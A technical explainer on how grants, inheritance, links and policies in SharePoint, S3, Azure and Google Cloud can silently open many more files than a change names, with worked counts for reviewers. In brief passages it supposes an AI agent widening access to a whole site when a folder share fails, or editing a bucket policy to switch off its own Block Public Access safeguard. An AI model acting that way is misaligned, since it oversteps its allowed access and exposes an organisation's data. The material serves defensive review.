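SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing and sharing an organisation's files. OneDrive for work accounts gives each employee a personal space that uses the same permission system. A SharePoint site contains libraries, which contain folders and files, and permissions normally pass down from site to library to folder to file. Any file or folder can also have its own permissions, which makes it harder to predict which items inside a folder someone can open after being given access to that folder.

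### Permission scopes

Microsoft calls an object with its own access control list a *permission scope*. In practice, the scope covers that object and everything below it that still inherits its list. The folder of 75,000 files in Microsoft's example adds only one scope to its library, for a total of two. A reviewer could read one list to find out who can open any of those files.

Most new scopes come from sharing. According to Microsoft's *Customize permissions for a SharePoint list or library*, when someone shares a single file, SharePoint stops the file from inheriting permissions, copies those it had inherited into its own list, and adds the recipients. The file is then open to more people than the files beside it. So a file with its own permissions isn't necessarily confidential, though someone can make it confidential by removing people from its list.

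Microsoft's documented limits, as of October 2026, are:

| What the limit applies to | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes in one library | 50,000 | Maximum |
| Scopes in one library, recommended | 5,000 | Performance may suffer above this |
| Entries in one scope's list | 5,000 | Maximum |
| Items in one folder | 100,000 | Above this, the folder can neither stop inheriting nor start again |

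If a sharing request would exceed the last of these limits, SharePoint returns error 429, which usually means "too many requests, try again later". A program may therefore retry, but Microsoft warns that waiting doesn't help and that the permissions stay as they were. An agent that gives up on the folder might add the recipients to the whole site instead, which would probably work but would give them access to far more than the folder.

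### Whether a folder grant reaches files with their own permissions

Suppose a university keeps 5,000 files in a SharePoint folder named Contracts. Of these, 4,680 inherit the folder's permissions and 320 have their own. People shared 300 of the 320 with an extra colleague, and somebody restricted the other 20 to two lawyers. The university now wants to give read access to a group of 50 researchers who can't yet open any of the files.

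Under SharePoint's basic rule, a change to a folder's permissions does not apply to items that have stopped inheriting. The grant would therefore open 4,680 files, or 234,000 person-file pairs. Sharing a file once in SharePoint is enough to stop it from receiving later grants on its folder, whereas an individually shared file in Drive still receives all of them.

The Share button is an exception to this rule. Microsoft's *Sharing SharePoint folder items with unique permissions* describes a checkbox labelled "Share everything in this folder, even items with unique permissions", which users can clear in classic SharePoint, the older interface. The current interface has no checkbox and always shares everything, so the 50 researchers could also open the 20 contracts reserved for the lawyers.

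There are two exceptions. Microsoft says that sharing a folder affects only the items inside it that the person sharing can access. An owner can also turn on a control that blocks these automatic updates for a particular item.

Some requests give programs a similar choice. One SharePoint sharing method has a true-or-false parameter, `propagateAcl`, which Microsoft says determines whether to push permissions to items with unique permissions. PnP, a code library for SharePoint developers, offers the same choice when a program shares a folder. In its example, the setting is the second of two unlabelled `true` values at the end of a line, which a reviewer could easily overlook.

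An agent may well use Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's general interface for programs, where the equivalent request is called invite. Holvoet (2024), in *How to avoid parent pushing their own permissions to child*, reported that permissions granted on a folder through Graph also reached subfolders with broken inheritance, and asked how to prevent it. A Microsoft forum representative confirmed the behaviour and found no way to turn it off. This is only a forum exchange from two years ago, but Microsoft's list of parameters for invite still has no option to prevent it.

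The invite request's retainInheritedPermissions parameter determines whether an item keeps the permissions it inherited from above when someone shares it for the first time. Setting it to false would remove existing access to Contracts but would still share the 320 files inside. As in Drive, a successful reply lists the permissions created but not the files they give access to.

The results for Contracts depend on the route:

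| How the university makes the grant | Files opened to the 50 researchers |
|---|---|
| Share button, used by someone who can open all 5,000 files | 5,000 |
| Share button, used by someone who cannot open the lawyers' 20 files | 4,980 |
| Share button, after owners have blocked automatic updates on those 20 | 4,980 |
| Classic sharing with the checkbox cleared, or a request with propagateAcl set to false | 4,680 |
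| Graph invite, from an account that can open all 5,000 files | Probably 5,000 |

The classic option may still be available. According to a forum answer from August 2025 in *Issue with Sub Folder Permission Inheritance Not Breaking Properly* (2025), users can clear the checkbox while granting permissions in "Advanced Settings" under "Manage Access". A reviewer should test this on a harmless folder before relying on it.

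*External Guest Access to SharePoint Online sub folder with restricted permissions* (Scrivner, 2026) describes an administrator's surprise that an external guest, after being given access to a parent folder, could also view a subfolder restricted to two groups. A Microsoft moderator called this expected behaviour and recommended sharing only the subfolders the guest needed. An AI-generated answer on the same page suggested removing the guest from the parent folder, checking the subfolder's permissions and then sharing the parent again. Sharing the parent again could reopen the subfolder to the guest, based on Microsoft's description of folder sharing.

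### Finding the exceptions

To predict what a grant will open, a program has to find the items with their own permissions. Each item's HasUniqueRoleAssignments property records this, but a folder may have no property that shows whether anything inside it has stopped inheriting. In an exchange begun by Gove (2017), *Rest property to see if any items in folder have unique permissions*, another developer knew of none. That answer is nine years old, so the current documentation is worth checking, but a program that checks every item will get the right result either way. For Contracts, it would then need to read 321 permission lists, one for the folder and one for each item with its own permissions.

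A person can find items with unique permissions without using a program. If a library may contain such items, its Permissions page shows a warning with a "Show these items" link that lists them.

The number of files counted depends on which account does the counting. If an administrator who can open everything counts the files and a colleague with less access then presses Share, the count may be too high. Counting with a restricted account and sharing with a powerful one is more dangerous, because the count may be too low. An agent's program may have permission to write to every file in the organisation, in which case the push would miss few files.

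SharePoint can also make a small grant look like a large one. When someone shares a single file with a person, SharePoint gives that person "limited access" to the site so they can get to the file. This does not open anything else, and the entry can remain in the site's permissions after the file is no longer shared. A program that reads those permissions but ignores the access level will report that the person can read the whole site.

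### Restoring inheritance

Suppose the university makes the grant with the checkbox cleared, so the researchers can open 4,680 files. For the other 320 files, the grant is suppressed. If an administrator later restores inheritance on those files, the new read access is

```
50 × 320 = 16,000 person-file pairs
```

The command on the Permissions page is "Delete unique permissions", which sounds like a way to remove access. An administrator or agent could also have a good reason to use it, because Microsoft advises developers to review unique scopes regularly and keep their number down, and this change would remove 320 of them. A request to "clean up the permissions in Contracts" could therefore end with 50 researchers reading the lawyers' files.

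The change would also remove access from colleagues who could open one of the 300 shared files only because someone had added them to that file's list. They would probably complain, which might draw attention to the change, but just adding them back would leave the lawyers' 20 files open.

Breaking inheritance again would not restore the old permission lists either, because SharePoint deletes an item's custom permissions when the item resumes inheriting. The moderator who answered Scrivner told him to remove unwanted users by hand after stopping inheritance. Anyone restoring inheritance should save the existing permission lists first.

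When someone moves individually shared files into a folder, SharePoint keeps the files' separate permissions, and Microsoft cites security concerns as the reason. Files without their own permissions take on those of the new folder, as in Drive.

### Changes to the whole site

Many SharePoint sites are connected to a Microsoft 365 group, a membership list that also controls access to the site. The University System of New Hampshire tells site owners in its guide to inherited permissions that all members have the same level of access to the site's contents, including its files and folders. Members can also share those files with people outside the group. Adding someone to the group therefore gives them access to the entire site, although the request may include only the names of the person and the group.

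Adding a member to a site can also open files that a folder grant would miss. Suppose Contracts is on a site with 40 members. When people shared the 300 files individually, SharePoint copied the existing permissions into each file's new list, including the entry for the site's members. That entry would let a new member open those 300 files as well as the 4,680 that inherit. Only the lawyers' 20 files, where somebody removed the entry, would stay closed. New entries on a folder don't affect a file with separate permissions, but anyone who joins a group already on the file's own list can still open it.

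Changing the site from private to public has the same effect on a much larger scale, because Microsoft then adds Everyone except external users to the site's members by default. If the university has 20,000 internal accounts, the switch would admit 19,960 more people to Contracts:

```
19,960 × 4,980 = 99,400,800 person-file pairs
```

This covers only one folder, but the change would apply to the whole site. A safeguard that inspects only sharing requests would miss the change because it is made to the group's privacy setting. The same safeguard would also miss a file being moved in Drive.

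### Links that work only after someone opens them

An organisation link gives a person access only once they open it, which Microsoft calls *redemption*. Guests in the organisation's directory cannot redeem such a link.

Microsoft's software also redeems the link automatically for up to 100 individual recipients when a user sends it from SharePoint or OneDrive on the web, in an Outlook email or in a Teams chat. It does not do this for groups or for posts in Teams channels. So if a researcher posts an organisation link to Contracts in a channel and 35 colleagues without access click it, those 35 gain access, and other members of the organisation still could. A reviewer should record both how many people have redeemed the link and how many could.

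Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, reported that over half of the people it polled thought an organisation link gave access immediately, while 44% knew that each person must first redeem the link by opening it.

According to Office 365 IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026), by default, organisation links expire only if their creator sets a date. In March 2026, Microsoft began introducing a feature that lets administrators impose a limit of between 7 and 730 days, but the limit applies only to links created after it takes effect, so links from years ago may still work.

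Microsoft is also changing how links work, with a new sharing system scheduled for release between early October and the end of November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It gives each file or folder one main link, the "hero link", which by default works only for people who already have access. Users can later open the link to the organisation or, if policy allows, to anyone, and its address stays the same.

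Microsoft presents this as a convenience, since a sender can give a locked-out recipient access without sending a new link. But widening the audience can also activate every copy of the address already in circulation. For example, if somebody emailed the address of Contracts to a supplier in November, it would open nothing at first, but if a colleague set the link to "Anyone" the following March, the supplier could open the folder from the old email. The colleague could not easily find out where the address had gone. Policies that set expiry dates for older links do not apply to hero links.

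### Copilot and old grants

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can use an organisation's files to answer employees' questions. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, December 2026) reported Microsoft's position that Copilot shows users only organisational data they already have permission to view. By that account, Copilot doesn't give anyone access to files they couldn't already open. It does make people more likely to come across a file that an old permission grant left open.

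Employees can already find such files with SharePoint's ordinary search, but only if they look for them. An assistant can bring up a file when asked about something else. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, told John that permission systems relied on effort to deter curious people, whereas agents don't get tired or frustrated. This is a plausible reason to worry about a payroll file that thousands of employees have unknowingly been able to open for years.

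The risk of exposure through Copilot depends on how the content was shared. Eric Vigesaa, a Microsoft employee, explained in an online discussion (2025) that content shared with Everyone except external users can appear in Copilot's answers without anyone clicking a link. Files shared through links for specific people are also available to Copilot for those recipients immediately. A file shared through an organisation or "anyone" link becomes available to a person's Copilot only after that person redeems the link, so an old organisation link that few people opened is less of a concern than an old grant to all staff. However, some links are redeemed automatically, so a file can turn up in Copilot for someone who received the link by email but never clicked it.

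There is less evidence of actual harm than the publicity suggests. John's article opens with a fictional example from a comedy sketch, in which an employee learns from Copilot that she is about to lose her job. Bargury said his company, Zenity, had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access, but the article does not identify any of them, and Zenity sells a product to prevent them. Microsoft, which publishes guidance on cleaning up excessive permissions, calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Its claim carries some weight because it concerns a weakness in how customers use Microsoft's own products, but it doesn't show how many incidents have occurred.

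The article also mentions two better-documented problems: a 2026 software fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails, and an attack that researchers reported in 2025. Neither involved an employee finding a file through an old grant.

Administrators can use the Restricted Content Discovery setting to keep a site's content out of Copilot's answers. This makes accidental discovery less likely but does not change who has permission to open the files, so a reviewer counting newly accessible files should still include them.

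## Opening a storage bucket

Amazon S3 stores files as *objects* in containers called *buckets*. A bucket has no real folders, but an object's name can contain slashes, as in `press/2026/poster.jpg`. A single rule can cover every object whose name begins with the same string, called a *prefix*. Unlike Microsoft's setting for Copilot, S3's main safeguard, Block Public Access, stops strangers from opening objects. It doesn't delete the grants that gave them access, so those grants take effect again if it is turned off.

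Suppose a museum keeps 2 million objects in one bucket, mostly scans of its collection. Years ago, staff published 1,200 of them on a website by giving each one a preset access control list (ACL) called public-read, which lets everyone read it. The museum later turned on Block Public Access for the bucket, so strangers can't currently read anything in it. It has not turned on the setting for its whole AWS account.

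### How S3 reaches a decision

A stranger can get permission to read an object mainly through the bucket policy or the object's ACL. The *bucket policy* is a document attached to the bucket, and its rules can cover any or all of the objects in the bucket. An object's ACL covers only that object. Either is enough to allow a request, unless a rule in a policy denies it.

Some requests reach a bucket through an *access point*, a separately named entrance that has its own policy. Both the access point's policy and the bucket's policy must allow the request. Some bucket policies allow any request that an access point in a given account allows, so anyone who can create access points in that account can give more people access without editing the bucket policy.

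Block Public Access overrides all of these grants. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes four independent settings:

| Setting | Effect on new public grants | Effect on existing public grants |
|---|---|---|
| BlockPublicAcls | S3 refuses to save a public ACL | None |
| IgnorePublicAcls | S3 saves public ACLs but ignores them | S3 ignores them |
| BlockPublicPolicy | S3 refuses to save a public policy | None |
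| RestrictPublicBuckets | S3 saves the policy but admits only AWS services and authorised users in the owner's account | The same restriction applies |

Administrators can apply these settings to an access point, a bucket or a whole account. They can also apply them to an organisation, which is a group of accounts managed together, but only all four at once. When settings differ between levels, S3 uses the most restrictive combination. If IgnorePublicAcls is on for the account, turning it off for one bucket doesn't open that bucket. But if someone later turns it off for the account, every bucket without its own protection could open at once. Older buckets are the most likely to lack that protection, because S3 turns on Block Public Access by default only for buckets created since 28 April 2023, according to AWS's *ACCT.08*.

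For a stranger's request to read an object, the rules come down to this:

```
a policy denies the request                                → refuse
the bucket policy lets everyone read the object,
    and RestrictPublicBuckets is off at every level        → allow
ACLs are enabled, the object's ACL lets everyone read it,
    and IgnorePublicAcls is off at every level             → allow
otherwise                                                  → refuse
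```

AWS recommends setting BlockPublicPolicy for the whole account because a bucket policy can grant permission to change that bucket's Block Public Access settings. An agent that can edit the policy could give itself that permission, turn off the bucket's protection, and then make the bucket public. An account-level setting would still block the public policy.

### What AWS counts as public

AWS considers an ACL public if it grants anything to the All Users or Authenticated Users group. For a bucket policy, it starts by assuming that the policy is public and changes that verdict only if every grant is limited to fixed values, such as a named account, a range of network addresses or a particular private network. This policy passes the test:

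```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::museum-archive/*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-91237329"}}
}
```

The policy lets anyone read the objects, but only from one private network on AWS. It would be public without that condition, or if the condition accepted `vpc-*`, which matches the identifier of every such network.

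A non-public policy can still admit a great many people:

| Whom the policy admits | Public under AWS's test? |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with no condition | Yes |
| Everyone in half of the older IPv4 address space (0.0.0.0/1) | Yes |
| Everyone in one /8 range, which has 16,777,216 addresses | No |
| Another company's AWS account | No |

Block Public Access would therefore let the museum give a supplier's account access to all 2 million objects. A safeguard that checks only whether a policy is public would also allow the change.

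S3 tests whether the policy as a whole is public, so removing a public rule can restore access that another rule grants. In AWS's example, one policy grants access to both a second company's account and the public. The public rule makes the whole policy public, so with RestrictPublicBuckets on, S3 blocks the second company as well as the public. If an administrator deletes the public rule, the second company regains its access. If that company's rule covered the museum's whole bucket, the deletion would open 2 million objects to the company.

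### Seven changes to one bucket

The museum now wants to publish its press images, which are the 35,000 objects with names beginning `press/`. They include 200 of the 1,200 objects with public ACLs. Another 4,000 objects have names beginning `press-embargoed/`, and none of them has a public ACL. All four settings are on for the bucket, ACLs are enabled, and the museum's account owns every object.

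| Change | Objects strangers can newly read |
|---|---|
| Turn off BlockPublicAcls only | 0 |
| Turn off IgnorePublicAcls only | 1,200 |
| Turn off all four settings | 1,200 |
| Turn off all four and let everyone read `press/*` | 36,000 |
| Turn off only the two policy settings and let everyone read `press/*` | 35,000 |
| Turn off only the two policy settings and let everyone read `press*` | 39,000 |
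| Turn off all four and let everyone read the whole bucket | 2,000,000, plus later uploads |

An administrator who tries to add the press policy while BlockPublicPolicy is on will get an error. The museum needs to turn off only BlockPublicPolicy and RestrictPublicBuckets. Turning off all four Block Public Access settings would also open 1,000 old objects unrelated to the press, because their ACLs have no effect only while IgnorePublicAcls is on.

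The missing slash in `press*` matters because S3 compares strings. The pattern matches `press-embargoed/` as well, so it opens another 4,000 objects.

A policy, like a grant on a folder, also covers later uploads that match its pattern, while an old ACL covers only its own object. But if the museum still runs an upload program that requests public-read for each new file, turning off all four settings would let that program publish files again.

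Someone can remove Block Public Access from a bucket without naming a recipient, just as they can when turning inheritance back on in Drive. A single delete operation on the bucket is enough, and it requires the same permission as changing the settings.

### Turning access lists off

The museum could make the 1,200 old grants ineffective by disabling ACLs on the bucket. AWS's *Controlling ownership of objects and disabling ACLs for your bucket* explains that this also makes the bucket's owner the owner of every object in it. S3 keeps the old ACLs, however, so while ACLs are disabled the grants are suppressed grants, as they are under IgnorePublicAcls. S3 restores the old ACLs if someone enables ACLs again, which would open the 1,200 objects if IgnorePublicAcls were off.

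Disabling ACLs can also open objects, because it makes the bucket owner the owner of every object in the bucket. Suppose a photography contractor uploaded 50,000 of the 2 million objects in the museum's bucket from its own AWS account, under a setting that let it keep ownership. A bucket policy cannot grant access to objects that another account owns, so a public policy on the whole bucket would open only the other 1,950,000. If the museum then disabled ACLs, it would own the contractor's 50,000 too, and the existing policy would open them.

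AWS advises owners to first move any permissions they still need from ACLs to the bucket policy. If the names of the 1,200 objects share no prefix, listing each one would make the policy very long, and an administrator might be tempted to let everyone read the whole bucket instead.

### Listing a bucket and reading its objects

In S3, listing a bucket's objects and reading their contents are separate permissions. According to AWS, READ in a bucket's ACL lets someone list its objects, while READ in an object's ACL lets them read that object's contents. In a policy, the corresponding actions are `s3:ListBucket` and `s3:GetObject`.

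If the museum applied public-read to the bucket itself, with Block Public Access off, strangers could see 2 million object names but could still read only the 1,200 objects with their own public ACLs. As with folder names in Drive, the names alone could reveal donors or planned purchases. The list would also make the 1,200 readable objects easy to find, because a stranger could try every name on it.

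If strangers can't list a bucket's objects, they need to know an object's name to read it. That offers little protection if the names follow a pattern such as `scan-000001.jpg`, or if old web pages still link to the objects. A reviewer should count an object as open if anyone who knows its name can read it, and should record access to the names separately.

### Google Cloud Storage and Azure

Google Cloud Storage has close equivalents to both S3 controls. *Uniform bucket-level access* turns off the ACLs on individual objects, so only policies determine access. An administrator can restore the old ACLs within 90 days. After that the change is permanent, so the old grants cannot return years later as they can in S3.

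Google's Storage Object Viewer role lets its holder list objects as well as read them, so granting it to allUsers on a bucket discloses every object's name along with its contents. *Public access prevention* overrides grants to allUsers and allAuthenticatedUsers, and an administrator can enforce it on a single bucket or on a whole project, folder or organisation. The overridden grants stay on record and take effect again once the setting is no longer enforced at any level.

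Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, calls its objects *blobs* and keeps them in containers inside a *storage account*. Each container has one of three access levels for people who haven't signed in:

| Container access level | What an anonymous visitor can do |
|---|---|
| Private | Nothing |
| Blob | Read a blob by its exact name |
| Container | List the blobs and read them |

The storage account's AllowBlobPublicAccess setting determines whether these levels have any effect. When it is false, anonymous visitors can't get into any container. Changing it to true opens every container set to Blob or Container, so the reviewer has to check all of them, including ones that nobody has touched for years. It is worth trying the change first on an account that holds only harmless test files.

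These settings don't apply to signed links, which carry their own permission. A signed link can still give anyone who has it access to a Google bucket under public access prevention or an Azure account that blocks anonymous access.

### The 38-terabyte link

Microsoft AI researchers published a link of this kind in a public GitHub repository that offered code and models for image recognition, with instructions to download the model files from Azure. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, dates the link's first appearance to 20 July 2020.

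The link contained a *shared access signature* (SAS) token, a signed string that gives its holder access to Azure storage. The token's creator chooses which operations it allows, when it expires, and what it covers, from a single file to a whole storage account. When Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed storage, the token covered the entire account and allowed full control until October 2051.

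Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data. It included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Full control meant that a stranger could also change or delete files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have put malicious code in the models, because files in their format can run code when loaded. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that anyone had done so.

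The original token was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone extended access by 30 years. A token's signature covers its expiry date, so extending it required a new token. Whoever made the new token had another chance to limit it to the model files. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft revoked the token two days later, almost three years after the link first appeared.

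In its own account, Microsoft (2023) does not say how much data was exposed. It describes the material as two former employees' backups and their Teams messages with colleagues, and reports that the exposure affected no customer data. This is compatible with Wiz's count, since two people could easily have exchanged messages with 357 others. Wiz sells tools for finding such tokens and Microsoft was defending its own product, so both had an interest in how the incident looked, but they agree on the cause.

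Microsoft also disclosed that its scanner had already found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. The public repository was the right place to scan. Checking the storage account would not have helped much, because its settings showed it as private. The researchers used an *account SAS*, a type of token that is signed on the user's own computer with the account's key. Azure keeps no record of these tokens, so an administrator cannot list the tokens for an account or find out who has them. A reviewer should therefore include them in the unlisted remainder.

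To revoke an account SAS, the owner has to replace the key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key.

### Token rules since 2023

Azure administrators can now make the service reject long-lived tokens. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes how to set a maximum token lifetime for a storage account and choose one of two actions for tokens that exceed it. "Log", the default, accepts them and can record their use. "Block", which was not in an older version of the instructions, rejects them. With a one-day limit and the action set to Block, Azure would have rejected the 2051 token. The limit cannot block tokens tied to a stored access policy, a separate set of rules kept on the server.

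Microsoft recommends a different type, the *user delegation SAS*, which relies on a person's sign-in credentials instead of the account key and lasts at most seven days. It already existed in 2023, but two additions in 2026 make it easier to limit:

- A token can cover one prefix within a container, as despindola (2026), in *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*, announced for Microsoft in April. Previously the choice was one blob or the whole container.
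- A token can work only for one named person, who has to sign in to use it. Microsoft released this as a preview in February, according to ellievail (2026), in *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*. A reviewer should check whether it is still a preview.

Someone could probably still repeat the researchers' mistake on an account with default settings. Microsoft confirms that an account accepts requests authorised with its key unless an administrator turns this off, and the expiration policy is optional. The newer tokens don't suit a public download page, because a seven-day link would soon stop working and the page's readers aren't known in advance. Wiz's advice to keep files for outsiders in a separate storage account would have worked better, because even a token for that whole account could not have exposed the workstation backups.

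### Counting what a large bucket would open

S3 returns up to 1,000 names per listing request, so a program could list the 2 million objects in the museum's bucket in 2,000 requests. Finding the public ACLs takes much longer, because the program has to request each object's ACL separately. At 100 requests a second, checking them all would take about five and a half hours, and checking a billion would take about 116 days.

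The result could also be wrong. AWS warns that a request for an object's ACL returns the permissions S3 is currently enforcing, so the 1,200 objects look private while IgnorePublicAcls is on, and each shows only its owner while ACLs are disabled. A program could check all 2 million objects, find no public grants and wrongly conclude that turning off Block Public Access is harmless.

For a large bucket, the reviewer can use S3 Inventory, which produces a daily or weekly file listing the objects. AWS says that it does this without making listing requests or affecting the bucket's request rate. The procedure is:

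1. Record the Block Public Access settings at every level, whether ACLs are enabled, the bucket policy and the policies of all access points.
2. Set up an inventory that includes each object's ACL and owner. If the bucket keeps old versions of objects, include those too.
3. For a proposed policy, count the names that match its pattern. A database query can do this without contacting the bucket.
4. For a change to IgnorePublicAcls or to whether ACLs are enabled, decode the ACL field and count the objects that grant access to All Users or Authenticated Users.
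5. Combine the two sets, count each object once, and subtract any that strangers can already read.

The fourth step needs a test first. AWS's *Working with the Object ACL field* shows how a public grant appears in the inventory, but not whether it still appears while IgnorePublicAcls is on. The reviewer can check by uploading a harmless object with a public-read ACL to a test bucket that has ACLs enabled, IgnorePublicAcls on and BlockPublicAcls off. S3 will accept the object but ignore the grant. If the next inventory shows the grant, the field can reveal grants that IgnorePublicAcls suppresses.

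If it doesn't, the museum can add a temporary rule to the bucket policy that denies all access from outside its account. With that rule in place, it can turn off IgnorePublicAcls and read the stored ACLs. The rule would interrupt legitimate outside access. This approach is a poor option if IgnorePublicAcls is on for the whole account, because turning it off there could open other buckets that have no deny rule.

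The inventory can also be incomplete. AWS notes that a report occasionally marks an ACL as "UNAVAILABLE" after a recent change, and those objects count as unlisted until a later report includes their ACLs. New uploads are also missing, so if the museum adds 3,000 objects a day, a weekly report could be short by about 21,000 just before the next one arrives. This hardly matters for a policy on the whole bucket, since every new object will be open anyway. For a change that revives old ACLs, the museum should stop any program that still uploads files with public-read, then wait for a fresh report before turning anything off.

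## Granting a role on a cloud folder, project or cluster

The museum's policy could open only one bucket. On Google Cloud, an administrator can also grant read access at a higher level, where a single entry covers every bucket below it. Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources as a tree. The *organisation* at the top represents the whole company. The *folders* below it hold projects and other folders instead of files. Each *project* holds the working resources, such as buckets, databases and virtual machines (computers simulated in software).

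Administrators can attach an allow policy to each of these levels and to many individual resources. An entry in the policy gives principals a *role*, a named collection of permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, the effective policy for a resource is the union of its own allow policy and those it inherits. A narrower policy at a lower level therefore doesn't remove inherited access. If a project's policy lets someone administer virtual machines, that person can administer every machine in the project, including one whose own policy lists only other people.

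Adding a more limited role does not reduce the access a person already has. Suppose an agent is told to make an editor "read-only" on one resource, and it adds the Viewer role there. The request succeeds, but the person can still edit because the Editor role on the project still applies. Similarly, if somebody already has a role with no conditions, adding a second entry for the same role that expires in July has no effect, as Google Cloud explains, and the person still has the role in August.

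### One folder, 126 buckets

Suppose a hospital has a Google Cloud folder named Research with 14 projects, each containing 9 buckets. A group of 25 analysts needs to read the buckets in one project, and three of the analysts already have that access. An administrator gives the group the Storage Object Viewer role on the folder instead of the project.

| Where the administrator grants the role | Buckets covered | New person-bucket pairs |
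|---|---|---|
| The one project | 9 | 22 × 9 = 198 |
| The Research folder | 14 × 9 = 126 | 25 × 126 − 3 × 9 = 3,123 |

The two requests differ only in the resource they name. The folder grant also covers future projects. If a colleague creates a fifteenth project in Research with another 9 buckets, the analysts can read those too, which adds 225 pairs. Google Cloud automatically makes the colleague the project's Owner and records this in the project's own policy. The analysts don't appear in that policy because their grant is on the folder, so the new project can look private to the colleague.

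Some resources have no policy of their own. Google Cloud gives the example of log buckets, which store records of activity. An administrator can grant access to them only at a higher level, such as the project, so a program that looks for exposed resources by reading each resource's policy will miss them.

### Deny policies

Google Cloud has no equivalent of Drive's limited-access folder, which stops inheriting from its parent. To make an exception, an administrator can use a *deny policy*, which blocks chosen principals from using chosen permissions whatever roles they have. Google Cloud's *Deny policies* explains that the system checks these policies before any allow policy.

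If one of the 14 projects holds patient scans, the hospital could attach a deny policy to that project to stop the analysts from listing or reading its objects. The grant on the folder would then open 117 buckets instead of 126. The policy has to cover both permissions, because listing objects reveals their names. It is also safer to attach the policy before making the grant and allow time for it to take effect, because access changes on Google Cloud are not always immediate.

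Administrators can attach deny policies only to an organisation, folder or project, so the hospital couldn't put one on a single bucket. Google also lets these policies deny only some permissions, so the reviewer should check Google's current list before relying on one.

The analysts' grant on the patient scans would be a suppressed grant. Deleting the deny policy or adding the analysts' group to its list of exceptions would open the project's 9 buckets to all 25 analysts.

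Changing a label can have a similar effect, even though the request doesn't include a principal. Deny rules can depend on *tags*, which are labels such as `env: prod` that administrators attach to projects and other resources. In one of Google's examples, a rule prevents everyone outside an administrators' group from deleting projects tagged "prod". A user named Bola has a role that lets him delete projects, but the rule limits him to those tagged "dev" or "test". If someone changed a project's tag from "prod" to "test", Bola could delete it. Allow policies can also have tag conditions, so adding a tag can extend a role to a project where it didn't previously apply.

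### Azure and AWS

Azure also has four levels: management group, subscription, resource group and resource. A subscription is roughly comparable to a Google Cloud project, but it has another level, the resource group, inside it. Roles on Azure add up in the same way. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* gives the example of someone who has the Contributor role, which allows changes, on a subscription and the Reader role on a resource group inside it. The Reader role has no effect, so the person can still make changes in that resource group.

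An Azure role can also contain a list called NotActions, which subtracts actions from that role only. It isn't a denial, so a person may still get those actions from another role.

Azure's closest equivalent to a deny policy is the *deny assignment*, but customers cannot create one directly, according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*. They can get one by choosing deny settings for a deployment stack, which is a set of resources that Azure manages together. This makes it harder on Azure to grant a role widely and then exclude one sensitive part.

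The widest Azure scope is the root management group, which contains every subscription in an organisation's directory. New subscriptions go there by default. A role granted on this group applies to everything the organisation keeps on Azure, and Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* advises making only "must have" assignments there.

A safeguard can often recognise a wide Azure grant from the request alone. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* shows that the scope is a path, and within a subscription a shorter path means a wider grant:

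```
/subscriptions/{id}/resourceGroups/pharma-sales     one resource group
/subscriptions/{id}                                 the whole subscription
```

An agent that drops the end of the path has opened every resource group in the subscription.

On AWS, a company can arrange its accounts in a tree of organisational units, but the authorisation policies attached to that tree only limit permissions and never grant them. *Service control policies* (SCPs) limit what users and roles in the company's accounts can do. *Resource control policies* (RCPs) limit who can use the company's resources, and AWS notes that these also apply to outsiders. AWS's *SCP evaluation* adds that an account can use a permission only if an SCP allows it at every level from the root down to the account, whereas on Google Cloud a grant at any one level is enough.

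A wide grant on AWS therefore comes from a policy on a user, a role or a resource. If the hospital had 14 AWS accounts with 9 buckets each, it could create a role in one account and let it read every bucket there by using an asterisk for the resource. Anyone who can take on the role could then read those 9 buckets. A deployment template could create the same role in all 14 accounts, which would open all 126 buckets. The reviewer would then need to check which accounts the template covers and whether it runs automatically in new ones.

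Loosening a limit can also open resources on AWS. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes effective permissions as those that the limits allow and the other policies also grant. If a service control policy (SCP) had blocked that role from reading storage in all 14 accounts, removing the SCP would let the role read 126 buckets at once. Removing an RCP could likewise let a supplier read a bucket whose old policy still grants it access.

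| Platform | Levels, widest first | Effect of a policy or role near the top | What can override a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Organisation, folder, project, resource | Can grant access to everything below | Deny policies |
| Azure | Management group, subscription, resource group, resource | Can grant access to everything below | Deny assignments, which customers cannot create directly |
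| AWS | Organisation root, organisational unit, account | SCPs and RCPs limit access and grant none | SCPs, RCPs and denials in other policies |

Google Cloud also has *principal access boundary policies*, which limit the resources a principal is eligible to access. Removing one can also make old grants take effect again.

### Roles that can change the rules

Some roles give little direct access but let their holder grant all the rest. On Google Cloud, the permission to look for is `setIamPolicy`. Its *Access control for organization resources with IAM* warns that on an organisation, folder or project, this permission lets a user "grant all other permissions".

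Counting the buckets a role makes readable can understate the access it gives. The Organization Administrator role includes `setIamPolicy` for organisations, folders and projects, but no permission to read stored objects. If the hospital gave a consultant this role on the Research folder, a program that counted newly readable buckets would correctly report zero, but the consultant could then give herself Storage Object Viewer on the folder and read all 126 buckets.

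The reviewer should count the power to set policy as new access in its own right. Here the consultant gains that power over one folder and 14 projects. The reviewer should list the 126 buckets separately, as buckets she could open with one more request. Including them in the ordinary count would suggest that she can already read them, and leaving them out would make the role look harmless.

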